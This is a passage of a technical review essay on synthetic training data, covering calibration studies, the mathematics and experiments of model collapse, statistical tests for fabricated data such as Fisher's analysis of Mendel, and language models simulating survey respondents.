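A recent medical study also had mixed results. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana, a general image generator, to create 300 images for each of three tasks, half showing a disease and half not. They trained classifiers on these images alone and tested them on real patients. For pneumonia and kidney stones, they also trained classifiers on 300 real images.

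The classifiers trained on synthetic images separated sick patients from healthy ones nearly as well as those trained on real images. For kidney stones, the chance of ranking a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it was 0.71 after training on synthetic images and 0.75 after training on real images, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In the main tests for pneumonia and kidney stones, the predicted risks were closer to the actual ones after training on synthetic images.

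But the pneumonia result reversed on a second collection of chest X-rays, where training on real images generally gave better calibration. For retinal detachment, VisionFM, a large model specialised in eye images, was better calibrated than the classifier trained on synthetic images over several ranges of risk. In these additional tests, the classifiers trained on synthetic images generally overestimated risk.

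Overestimating the risk of disease is also different from being overconfident. A model that gives a healthy patient a 40% chance of pneumonia, when 10% would be right, overestimates the risk but is less sure than it should be that the patient is healthy. Some of the overestimation may come from the balanced training sets. If an image fits a healthy eye and a detached retina equally well, the right probability of disease is 0.5 in a training set where half the eyes are diseased, but 0.11 in the public test set, where only 11% of the eyes had a detached retina. Balancing can't explain the reversal for pneumonia, because the real training set was balanced too.

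The study plots calibration but gives no ECE, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. The real-image runs also had an advantage, since each used a new random sample of 300 images while the synthetic runs reused the same 300. Nano Banana may have trained on some of the public test images, as Peng and colleagues point out for the eye data, and that would favor the synthetic runs.

### Changing only the source

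A cleaner experiment would use the same questions and equally accurate and varied answers, and change only whether a person or a model wrote the answers. *SCALE* (2026), which trained classifiers on pathology images, comes closest. Experts disagree about some of these images, so *SCALE* softened the labels according to how much the experts agreed. It compared using their real agreement with using a synthetic estimate of it, and kept the images and classifiers the same.

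Across eight models, expected calibration error on the images that experts disagreed about was 0.191 with ordinary labels, 0.123 with labels based on real expert agreement, and 0.135 with labels based on synthetic estimates of that agreement. Softening every label by the same amount gave 0.151. The synthetic estimates produced about four fifths of the improvement from real agreement, without requiring several experts to examine every image. Ranking performance hardly changed, so better diagnosis doesn't explain the gain.

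This is good evidence that synthetic labels can reduce overconfidence when they include information about uncertainty. It doesn't show what happens when a generator also supplies the images or the diagnoses. The increase in ECE from using synthetic labels, about 0.012 here, may also differ in other fields.

*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) looks for the cause in the training examples. The researchers had Gemma 27B, a language model, write new datasets for tasks that already had human ones. They trained models on each dataset and recorded how confident the models became in the correct label of each example. For judging the sentiment of a text and labelling parts of speech, the synthetic datasets had a mix of easy, ambiguous and hard examples similar to that of the human datasets. Gemma produced no hard examples for a task where each text can have several labels,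 and failed to produce easy ones for a grammar task.

A model trained without hard examples might well be too confident when it is later given one, although the study measured the datasets and not the calibration of the trained models. The same generator, with prompts that described how difficult the examples should be, missed the hard cases in one task and the easy cases in another, which suggests why a general answer is hard to find.

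### Comparison of the experiments

| Study | Synthetic data | Comparison | Effect on calibration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Requests and responses from an OpenAI model | Human-written requests and responses | Worse | The collections differ in variety, topic and tone |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Not separated from other post-training data | The same models before post-training | Worse | Can't isolate synthetic data |
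| Du and colleagues | A model's own unfiltered examples | The same model with real examples only | Worse | Contradictory accuracies |
| Xie and colleagues | A model's own checked answers, on three of seven tasks | The same model before fine-tuning | Better | Real labels and verdicts taught the confidence |
| Zhang and colleagues | A model's own answers, scored by a better-informed copy | The same model before self-distillation | Smaller gap, despite higher confidence | Accuracy rose at the same time |
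| Singh and colleagues | Images from Stable Diffusion | Real photographs | Slightly worse alone, better in a mixture | Large difference in accuracy, and no direction of error |
| Peng and colleagues | Medical images from Nano Banana | Real medical images | Better in two tests, worse in others | Small training sets, and plots without ECE |
| *SCALE* | Estimated agreement between experts | Real agreement between experts | Better than ordinary labels, slightly worse than real agreement | Only the estimate of doubt is synthetic |

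## How rare cases disappear, in one round and over many

Most of these experiments measured expected calibration error (ECE), which gives rare cases almost no weight. A model can lose rare cases after one round of training on generated data, and later models trained on its output can lose many more.

### Missing by chance

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease and a perfect generator produces 1,000 patient records. The chance that none of them includes the disease is $(1-0.001)^{1000}$, or 37%. If none does, a model that learns only the frequencies in these records will give the disease a probability of zero, whatever the symptoms.

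The model also often overestimates how common the disease is. Two or more of the 1,000 patients have the disease 26% of the time, and the model then makes it at least twice as common as it really is. These overestimates balance the underestimates, so the expected frequency is still right.

Overrepresented diseases also offset the missing ones, which makes the loss easy to overlook. Suppose 200 different diseases each affect one patient in 1,000, so a fifth of all patients have one. On average, about 74 of these diseases are missing from the generated records. The other 126 appear too often, so rare diseases as a group still make up a fifth of the records. But 7.4% of real patients have a disease to which the new model assigns zero probability.

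A sample of 1,000 real patients would miss as many diseases. Synthetic data make the loss worse because the sampling happens twice. If the generator learned from only 1,000 real patients, the chance that a given disease is missing from its output rises from 37% to 53%, and about 106 of the 200 diseases are missing.

The probability that a neural network gives to a case missing from its training data is harder to predict. Networks rarely give any output a probability of exactly zero, and a pretrained network may have learned about the disease from other data. Laplace's rule of succession would give a disease with no cases among 1,000 records a probability of 1 in 1,002. That is almost exactly the true rate in this example, but the rule would give the same probability to a disease that doesn't exist.

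### Removed by the sampler

Generating 10,000 patients instead of 1,000 cuts the chance of missing the disease to about 0.005%, if the generator gives the disease the right probability. More records don't help if the sampler is designed to remove unlikely outputs, as top-p and top-k sampling are. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position.

If a generator gives the diagnosis "normal" a probability of 0.999 and the rare disease 0.001, top-p sampling with $p=0.95$ never outputs the disease. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 without top-p would make the disease about 19 times rarer. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that this pruned text then becomes the next model's training set.

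Truncation works on one token at a time, so some rare cases escape it. If a report reaches the disease through three word choices, each with a probability of 0.1 against 0.9 for the alternative, the disease is just as rare, at 0.001. But top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps it, because the likelier word covers only 0.9 at each step and the sampler has to include the second one. Truncation is therefore more likely to remove a rare word than an equally rare combination of fairly common words.

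### The shrinking normal distribution

Repeated training is easiest to follow in the clinic with 100 patients and a standard deviation of 10. Someone fits a normal distribution to the readings, generates 100 new ones, throws the old ones away and repeats the process. The fitting uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. For a normal distribution, that means dividing the sum of squared deviations by $n$, which makes the variance slightly too small on average. After $t$ rounds, the expected variance is

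$$\mathrm{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With $n=100$, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds.

The mean changes too. Each round moves it at random, with a variance of $\sigma_t^2/n$, and nothing pulls it back. Adding up these movements gives a total variance of

$$\sigma_0^2\left[1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\right]$$

which is exactly the variance that the records have lost. After 100 rounds, the mean is typically off by about 8, while the generated patients look more and more alike. The uncertainty hasn't gone away. It has moved from the spread within a dataset, which a model trained on that dataset can learn, to the spread between datasets, which it can't.

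The 37% figure is also an average over many chains of training, and a few chains with a large variance pull it up. In the median chain, only about 13% of the variance is left, so the standard deviation has fallen from 10 to about 3.6. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single chain is what matters in practice, because developers of large language models can't afford to train many and average the results.

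Dividing by $n-1$ keeps the expected variance at 100% of its original value in every round, but the variance of a typical chain still shrinks. After 100 rounds, the median chain has about 36% of its original variance left, and the variance of every chain eventually falls to zero.

These losses are slow when datasets are large. With a million records per round, 100 rounds would leave 99.99% of the expected variance. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to $n$. For a rare case, though, what counts is how often it appeared in the original data. If it appeared $\lambda$ times, it survives $k$ rounds of replacement with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. Their more exact formula for rare cases in large datasets gives these chances of survival:

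| Appearances in the real data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

The expected number of times a rare case appears stays the same from round to round, so as some rare cases disappear, the ones that remain must become too common. A case that appeared once in the real data and is still present after 100 rounds appears about 50 times on average.

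### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model starts to lose the tails of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance. Besides limited samples, they attribute error to models that can't represent the true distribution and training procedures that don't find the best fit. They prove that a normal distribution fitted repeatedly to its own output, with the variance estimated by dividing by $n-1$, loses all its variance and, on average, drifts ever further from the original.

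They also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each 64-token passage with another 64 tokens, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. They measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so a perplexity of 34 means the model gave the actual tokens a geometric average probability of 1 in 34.

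Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Further rounds on generated text alone raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, which still left the models much better than before any fine-tuning. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real data in every round, the loss in performance was minor.

The generated text became more predictable overall and covered fewer real rare cases, but it also included a growing number of passages that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

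The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from repetition alone, because the researchers generated text with beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it removes unlikely text even in the first round.

### Keeping the earlier data

Shumailov and colleagues' main test threw away the real data after the first round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this practice, called replacing, with accumulating, in which each round's synthetic data join all the earlier data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. With replacement, the loss on held-out stories rose every round. With accumulation, it stayed the same or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests whether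 later models preserve the first dataset, whoever wrote it.)

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tested growing the synthetic dataset just as fast while discarding the older data. Performance still got worse, though more slowly.

Linear regression shows why. Let $E_1$ be the error of a regression fitted to the real data, and suppose that each later round generates as many records as there were real ones. After $t$ rounds, the expected error is

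$$E_t^{\text{replace}}=t\,E_1,\qquad E_t^{\text{accumulate}}=E_1\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac1{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1\approx1.64\,E_1$$

With replacement, every round adds the same amount of new noise. With accumulation, the records from round $i$ make up $1/i$ of the data when they arrive, so their noise has $1/i$ of the effect on the estimate and $1/i^2$ of the effect on its squared error. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times $E_1$ with replacement and 1.63 times $E_1$ with accumulation. With a purely synthetic dataset that grows every round, it is about 5.2 times $E_1$ and still rising.

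In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that accumulation also keeps a fitted normal distribution stable, even though the share of real data approaches zero. With 100 records per round, the expected variance settles at about 98% of the original. At that variance, about one generated patient in 800 has a reading more than 30 above the mean, compared with one real patient in 740.

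However, accumulating data does not correct the error bars. After 100 rounds of regression, the dataset has 100 times as many records as at the start, so a naive analysis gives a variance 100 times smaller. The true variance has grown by 63%, so the naive standard error is too small by a factor of about 13.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, including any rise in average loss, a loss that grows without limit, shrinking variance and the disappearance of the tail. Two groups looked at the same graph of a face generator's error, which doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped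 rising.

Even the *Nature* theorem combines two effects, drift in the mean and loss of the tails. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because the tails vanish. This growth also depends on how the variance is estimated. With a divisor of $n$ instead of $n-1$, the formulas above imply that the mean's expected squared drift never exceeds the original variance, so the distance stays bounded even though the distribution still shrinks to a point.

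Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic experiments, especially ones that delete all earlier data. But they still see "very real threats" in the tails of the distribution, where the rare cases are.

### Bounded error and the missing tail

That exception matters because a model's average error can stay small even when it loses many rare cases. Suppose a model gives a disease that affects one patient in 1,000 a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its average log loss rises by only 0.0014, which a developer would hardly notice. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own face generator, error rose much more slowly with accumulation than with replacement. With accumulation, the generator still produced both men and women, but it no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories.

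Filtering can undo the benefit of accumulation altogether. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider an institution that checks generated records against its own narrow sample, as a hospital might if it kept only the synthetic patients most like its own. They prove that the variance of the fitted normal distribution then falls to zero, even if nobody deletes a record from the dataset. The real records remain, but their share shrinks every round, and each new batch is narrower than the distribution that produced it.

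Adding fresh real data in every round is a stronger safeguard than keeping the old data. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analyse models that train on a share $\alpha$ of fresh data and $1-\alpha$ of the previous model's output. When the errors in each round are small, the effect of an error made $m$ rounds ago is multiplied by $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$. If every round adds an equally large error, then, up to constant factors, the total settles at about 5.3 times one round's error with 10% fresh data and 1.3 times with 50%.

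In their test on an artificial distribution with several clusters, the output after 20 rounds was stable with 90% fresh data and moderately degraded with 50%. With 10% fresh data, the output spread into regions that contained no real data. Its variance grew instead of shrinking, and a model trained on such output could be underconfident about common cases while still being wrong about rare ones.

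A second paper by the same researchers, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), shows that some loss remains even if every model learns its training data perfectly. In practice, diffusion models stop removing noise slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, which leaves the output a little blurred. With 50% fresh data, the process settles into a mixture where half of the output has gone through one round of blurring, a quarter through two, an eighth through three, and so on.

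Blurring removes fine detail first. Two nearby clusters merge after a few rounds, while broad features such as the mean and variance last much longer. More fresh data reduces the accumulated blurring but can't remove the blur from the latest round. Stopping a little later in each successive round, with the leftover noise shrinking towards zero, provably eliminates the build-up in the ideal case.

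### Predicting the loss of a rare group

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, propose a way for developers to predict, without training a whole chain of models, whether a rare group will survive. They train many models for one round each, on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and measure how often each model's output falls in the rare group. They then use the laws of probability to calculate how many rare examples the next training set is likely to contain. Combining the measurements with this calculation gives the chance that the group has shrunk below a chosen size after several rounds.

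They distinguish the whole rare group from its core, the most typical examples. In one experiment, they trained image generators on pictures of clothing in which bags were the rare group. Each round mixed real images with the previous model's output, some of it with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, so counting bags would not have revealed a problem, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had led the classifier to label other items as bags and had spread the real bags out from the core.

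Zhang and colleagues fixed their forecasts before running the full chains, which makes the test more convincing. The predicted risk of losing the core after six rounds was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of the ten kinds of model tested on simple two-dimensional data. It was off by 16.4 points for the tenth because that model's errors changed from round to round, though a short trial chain had shown signs of the problem. On the clothing images, the average error was 3.1 points, compared with 10.8 for a forecast based on the assumption that each model copies the proportions in its training data.

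The experiments used only 128 examples per round, so the numbers don't carry over to large models. The method also requires someone to specify which rare group to watch and what its typical members look like. That may be feasible for known diseases, but nobody has a list of everything rare in a web-scale dataset.

### Medical records

The most alarming results come from medical experiments by He and colleagues, who reset each new model to its original pretrained state and fine-tuned it only on the previous model's output. Any decline therefore had to come from the data, not from prolonged training of the same network.

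In one experiment, they used 790 clinical notes and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

| Round | Perplexity on real notes | Distinct medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 17 | 656 |
| First synthetic | 81 | 464 |
| Second synthetic | 214 | 379 |
| Third synthetic | 440 | 303 |
| Fourth synthetic | 787 | 222 |

In the experiment with 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures vanished from the sampled reports. On notes about glaucoma, the vocabulary of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, more than tripled instead. Most of the added words were irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer.

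Access to real images did not prevent the decline. Another model wrote reports on the same 9,781 real chest X-rays in every round, but it learned from reports its predecessor had written. By the fourth synthetic round, fewer than 1% of its reports were unique. The average detection rate for five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%, and false reassurance rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

Some of the paper's figures for this experiment conflict. It reports that detection of a collapsed lung fell from 82% to 30%, but also that the model reported a collapsed lung in 95% of all images and that it called 95% of the images normal. The general decline is too large for these conflicts to explain, but the figures for individual conditions are unreliable.

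Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until they were acceptable, without knowing which model had written each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65% in the next round and about 88% in the last two rounds. Because they changed more than half of the first model's text, that model seems to have been poor to begin with, and a better one might decline more slowly.

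The sampling settings make it hard to separate the effect of repeated training rounds from that of truncation. For the radiology reports, He and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, top-k sampling with $k=50$ and top-p sampling with $p=0.95$, which together remove unlikely words in every round. For the X-ray model, they used beam search. Sampling from the models' unaltered distributions would probably have preserved more of the rare findings, but they did not test this.

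### Mixing in real reports

He and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage, using GPT-2 and 5,000 radiology reports per round. They either replaced some of the synthetic reports with real ones or generated more synthetic reports each time. Perplexity on real reports started at about 5.4, and after four rounds it was as follows:

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
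| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 |
| 10,000 synthetic reports, rising to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic | 8.2 |
| 50% real, 50% synthetic | 6.8 |
| 75% real, 25% synthetic | 6.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first 25% of real data, but this did not restore variety to the generated reports. They contained only 43 different words, compared with 62 when all the training data were synthetic. A filter that favoured unusual real reports and realistic synthetic ones raised the count to 93, still a tiny fraction of the original vocabulary of several thousand words.

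This is the clearest sign that a model can have a good average loss and still cover the tail poorly. The model trained on the mixture evidently still gave the words of real reports reasonable probabilities, or its perplexity would have been much higher, but its sampled output left out most of those words. A developer who tested the model on real text would be fairly satisfied, yet a new model trained only on its output would learn almost nothing about rare findings.

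He and colleagues conclude that generating more synthetic reports made the decline worse. Their evidence is weak. The perplexity of 211.5 has a margin of ±209, and the larger datasets preserved slightly more vocabulary (84 words) and more medical terms. A safer conclusion is that the extra reports did not help much. In a similar test with X-rays, generating five times as many images improved a standard measure of image quality by only about 10%.

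### Perplexity and calibration

The paper describes the models as increasingly confident while they diverge from real medicine. Its evidence is perplexity, which after four purely synthetic rounds was 1.08 on the models' own output and 211.5 on real text. He and colleagues call this 196-fold difference a "confidence gap".

Low perplexity on a model's own output shows that the output is predictable, but not that the model is overconfident. A model that writes the same sentence every time has a perplexity of 1 on that sentence, and it would be perfectly calibrated if every real report were that same sentence too.

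High perplexity on real text doesn't show overconfidence either. A model that spread its probability evenly over 787 words, one of which was always correct, would have a perplexity of 787 despite being very unsure. For a well-calibrated model, the average log loss on real text equals the average entropy of its predictions on that text. Overconfidence means the loss is higher than the entropy. Measuring it would require the entropy of the models' predictions on real reports, but the researchers' comparison uses the models' own reports.

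The models may well have been overconfident. A network trained on little except a few stock phrases is likely to predict another stock phrase with near certainty, leaving very little probability for the actual word. That could explain the high perplexity, but it is a guess. False reassurance doesn't show whether the models were overconfident, because a report of "no acute findings" doesn't include a probability. Beam search could produce that phrase for every patient even if the model gave disease a 40% chance each time.

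The distinction makes little difference to the patient, because a report that omits a collapsed lung is dangerous whatever probability the model gave it. It does matter for the remedy, because recalibrating a model that can still detect the disease is much easier than restoring knowledge the model has lost.

### Replacement in practice

Few developers of large language models do anything like pure replacement. Schaeffer and colleagues point to Meta's Llama models, whose training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. Most of the Trinity model's synthetic text was rewritten web pages, so it started from documents that came from outside the generator. The theorems assume long chains in which every model learns only from the one before, which poorly describes how these models are trained.

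A model can train entirely on synthetic data without being part of such a chain. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In a wide range of settings, a model collapses only if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source of information. A model that learns from a single fixed generator trained on real data inherits that generator's gaps, but the gaps don't keep growing.

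Pure accumulation isn't quite realistic either, because developers have limited computing power and discard much of what they collect. Kazdan and colleagues tested this case by letting the data accumulate but training each model on a fixed-size sample of it. The models' loss rose slowly, without the rapid deterioration that replacing the data causes. A single round still removes as many rare cases, since commercial generators commonly use truncated sampling and developers filter the results.

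Hospitals could come closer than AI companies do to replacing real data with synthetic data if language models draft most new notes and physicians correct them only lightly. The real notes from earlier years would still preserve what doctors knew then, but they would contain nothing about a disease or drug side effect that first appeared later. A drafting model that has never seen the new condition may leave it out of its notes, and its successor would have to learn about it from those notes.

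## What tests for fabricated data reveal about generated data

A hospital that suspects its records are losing rare findings could use statisticians' methods for detecting fraud. People who invent data usually make it too regular, with results that fit the theory too well, groups that are too similar, and too few outliers. Generated data often has the same faults for other reasons, so some of the same tests apply to it.

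### Mendel's peas

Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, examined the pea experiments on which Gregor Mendel had founded genetics. In one of them, Mendel's theory predicts three round seeds for every wrinkled one. He counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled seeds, where the theory predicts 5,493 and 1,831. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the predicted count:

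$$\chi^2=\frac{(5474-5493)^2}{5493}+\frac{(1850-1831)^2}{1831}\approx0.26$$

If the theory is right and the seeds vary at random, chi-square averages 1 here, the number of degrees of freedom (the total is fixed, so one count determines the other). A large value is evidence against the theory. A very small value is also suspicious, but chance produces a value of 0.26 or less about 39% of the time.

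For all the experiments together, chi-square was 41.6 on 84 degrees of freedom, about half the value expected by chance. Fisher's figures imply that a total this low would occur about 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and estimated the probability at about 2 in 100,000.

Fisher also found that some of Mendel's results agreed with a wrong prediction. Mendel expected two thirds of the plants with a dominant trait to also carry the recessive one. He grew ten offspring from each plant and counted it as a carrier if any of them showed the recessive trait. But a carrier has a $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%, chance of producing ten offspring without that trait, so Mendel should have counted about 378 carriers among 600 plants. He reported 399, close to the 400 he expected. A later experiment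 also matched his wrong prediction, and Fisher calculated that agreement this close would occur by chance once in 444 trials. Synthetic data reproduce their generator's mistakes in the same way that data invented to fit a theory reproduce the theory's.

The test shows that Mendel's published counts are very unlikely to be a complete record of independent random experiments, but it doesn't prove that he cheated. Fisher concluded that someone had falsified most of the data, and suggested it was an assistant who knew what Mendel expected. Pires and Branco have a more innocent explanation. If Mendel repeated any experiment whose fit was among the worst fifth that chance would produce, and reported the better of the two results, the total would no longer be surprising. Mendel does mention several experiments without giving their results. Their model assumes that two thirds was the right prediction,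 however, so it doesn't deal directly with the 399 carriers. A developer who keeps only the most typical generated records can produce the same pattern without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Groups that are too alike

In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) tested whether the standard deviations of groups in psychology experiments differed from each other as much as they should. In one experiment, three groups of 15 people poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. The average amounts were very different, at about 40, 66 and 86 grams, but the standard deviations were nearly the same, at 25.09, 25.65 and 24.58.

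A standard deviation estimated from $n$ people has a standard error of roughly the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2n}$, which here is $25.11/\sqrt{30}$, or about 4.6 grams. The three standard deviations differed by only about half a gram. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, giving all three groups the same true standard deviation, and only 1.3% of the simulations produced standard deviations this similar. For the paper's three experiments together, the figure was 15 in 100,000.

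Simonsohn ran this test because he already thought the numbers looked odd, which makes the low probability less convincing. He therefore checked similar experiments by other researchers and found much more variation. He also obtained the raw data, which ruled out a reporting error and let him repeat the simulations without assuming a normal distribution. In a second case, the groups' averages were too similar and the individual scores were too evenly spread. Two institutions investigated, and the researchers in charge of the studies resigned.

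### Clinical trials and false alarms

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so any difference in age or weight between the groups at the start is due to chance. The p-value of such a difference is the probability that chance would produce one at least as large. Across many properly run trials, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The anaesthetist John Carlisle combines the p-values for all of a trial's baseline measurements into one number between 0 and 1. A number near either extreme means the trial's groups were more alike or more different than chance would usually produce. He applied the method to 5,087 trials in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). By chance, 10% of trials should fall within 0.05 of either extreme. The actual share was 15.2% among unretracted trials and 43% among the 72 retracted ones.

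Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, found an even higher share, 26.2%, in 568 trials from all fields of medicine. Most of the excess came from trials whose groups were too different, which made up 18.3% of the sample, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Groups were too alike in another 7.9% of trials.

Much of this may have innocent causes. Confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could explain about a fifth of Klang and Olsson's extreme results. Carlisle's method also assumes that measurements are independent, but heavier patients, for example, tend to have higher blood pressure. If all measurements within each trial had a correlation of 0.4, only 3.3% of the trials would count as too alike, which is fewer than expected by chance.

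Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, simulated properly randomised trials and tested whether their p-values were evenly spread. The test should have raised a false alarm for about 5% of trials, but it did so for 43.8% of those with skewed measurements, such as length of hospital stay, and 21.2% of those with rounded figures. Barnett's own method rarely raised a false alarm in these cases, but it caught only 16% of the simulated trials whose groups were too alike.

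False data are much easier to detect in individual records than in summary tables. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) reported false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patient data, and in 2% of the 373 others. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of having the spreadsheets, because he asked for them when a trial looked suspicious or came from certain countries. But 61 of the 73 trials with false data had unremarkable baseline tables, with a combined p-value above 0.01. In one 536-row spreadsheet, copied blocks became visible only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight.

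### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers now use language models to answer surveys in place of people. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT imitate 7,530 participants in a US election survey. The prompt gave each person's traits, such as age, race, education and politics, and the model rated that person's feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100.

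The generated ratings were close to the real ones on average but varied less. They reproduced the relationships between ratings and personal characteristics less well. When Bisbee and colleagues estimated these relationships, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those for real people, and 32% of the differing coefficients had the opposite sign. At least 15% of all the coefficients therefore had the wrong sign.

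That result came from GPT-3.5, but later studies also find too little variation. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) report severe homogenization and suggest that models favour the most common answer, which would have much the same effect as sampling at a low temperature. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated respondents varied less than real people on every question and showed only about 24% of the human variance. Part of the loss came from questions about serious moral wrongs, on which the simulated respondents nearly all agreed.

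Generated data with 24% of the variance of real data has about half the standard deviation, so a naive confidence interval is about half as wide as it should be. Even if the generated average were as accurate as one from the same number of real people, only about 66% of nominal 95% intervals would contain the true value.

The averages are often less accurate than that. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) cites a test by G. Elliott Morris and the survey firm Verasight in which language models missed the real results on two political questions by 4 to 23 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 3 points. The best model also almost never answered "don't know", though about 3% of people did. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. A later report for the firm, Morris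 and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (2026), found that simulated respondents also failed on non-political questions.

Correlations between answers can also be too strong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a study by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' views on different questions were too closely related. Real people's opinions predict each other less well, so a model trained on the simulated answers would probably be too confident when it predicted one opinion from another.

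### Single records and whole datasets

Every record in a dataset can be plausible even though the dataset as a whole is not. The clinic's generator, for example, makes patients too alike, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 10. Given a single reading, the best possible rule for guessing whether it is real or generated is right only 55% of the time. With 1,000 readings of each kind, the difference in spread is obvious.

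Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested simulated people as a group. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They then took the 95th percentile of these distances, to focus on the people whom the simulation represents worst, and divided it by the same figure for distances between real people. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as another real sample would:

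| Source of simulated people | World Values Survey | US election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real frequencies | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The method in the second row draws each answer independently, ignoring any connection between a person's answers, and still does better than all six language models. The Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that adds correlations between pairs of questions, does best. Both methods had an advantage because they learned from the same people used in the test. The six models were also mostly small or cheap. Larger ones such as GPT-5.4 came close to the independent draws or beat them, but none of the language model approaches Kumagae and Kaneko tried matched the copula.

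The models failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B generated people similar to typical respondents and left out unusual ones. In the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B generated some people whose combinations of answers were unlike any real respondent's. A test only for too little variation could miss the second problem.

Images are different, because a single one contains enough detail to show that it was generated. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained neural networks to tell real photographs from the output of diffusion models. Most were over 98% accurate, and the lowest accuracy was 86%. When the networks were given two sets of images from the same generator as a control, accuracy fell to between 50% and 51%, about what guessing would give.

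You et al. say that people often can't tell generated images from real ones, but their own experiment tested whether participants could tell apart two generators of similar quality. The participants did no better than chance. The generators date from 2024 or earlier, so images from newer ones may be harder to detect.

High accuracy at telling real images from generated ones also doesn't show that the difference matters for training. The networks had trouble telling them apart when they saw only the coarsest features of an image, and did well with finer detail. A network might label a picture of a dog as generated because of a faint texture that makes no difference to a model learning to recognise dogs. Still, replacing real images with generated ones made the researchers' image classifiers worse, while adding generated images to the real ones improved them.

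### Four checks for a synthetic dataset

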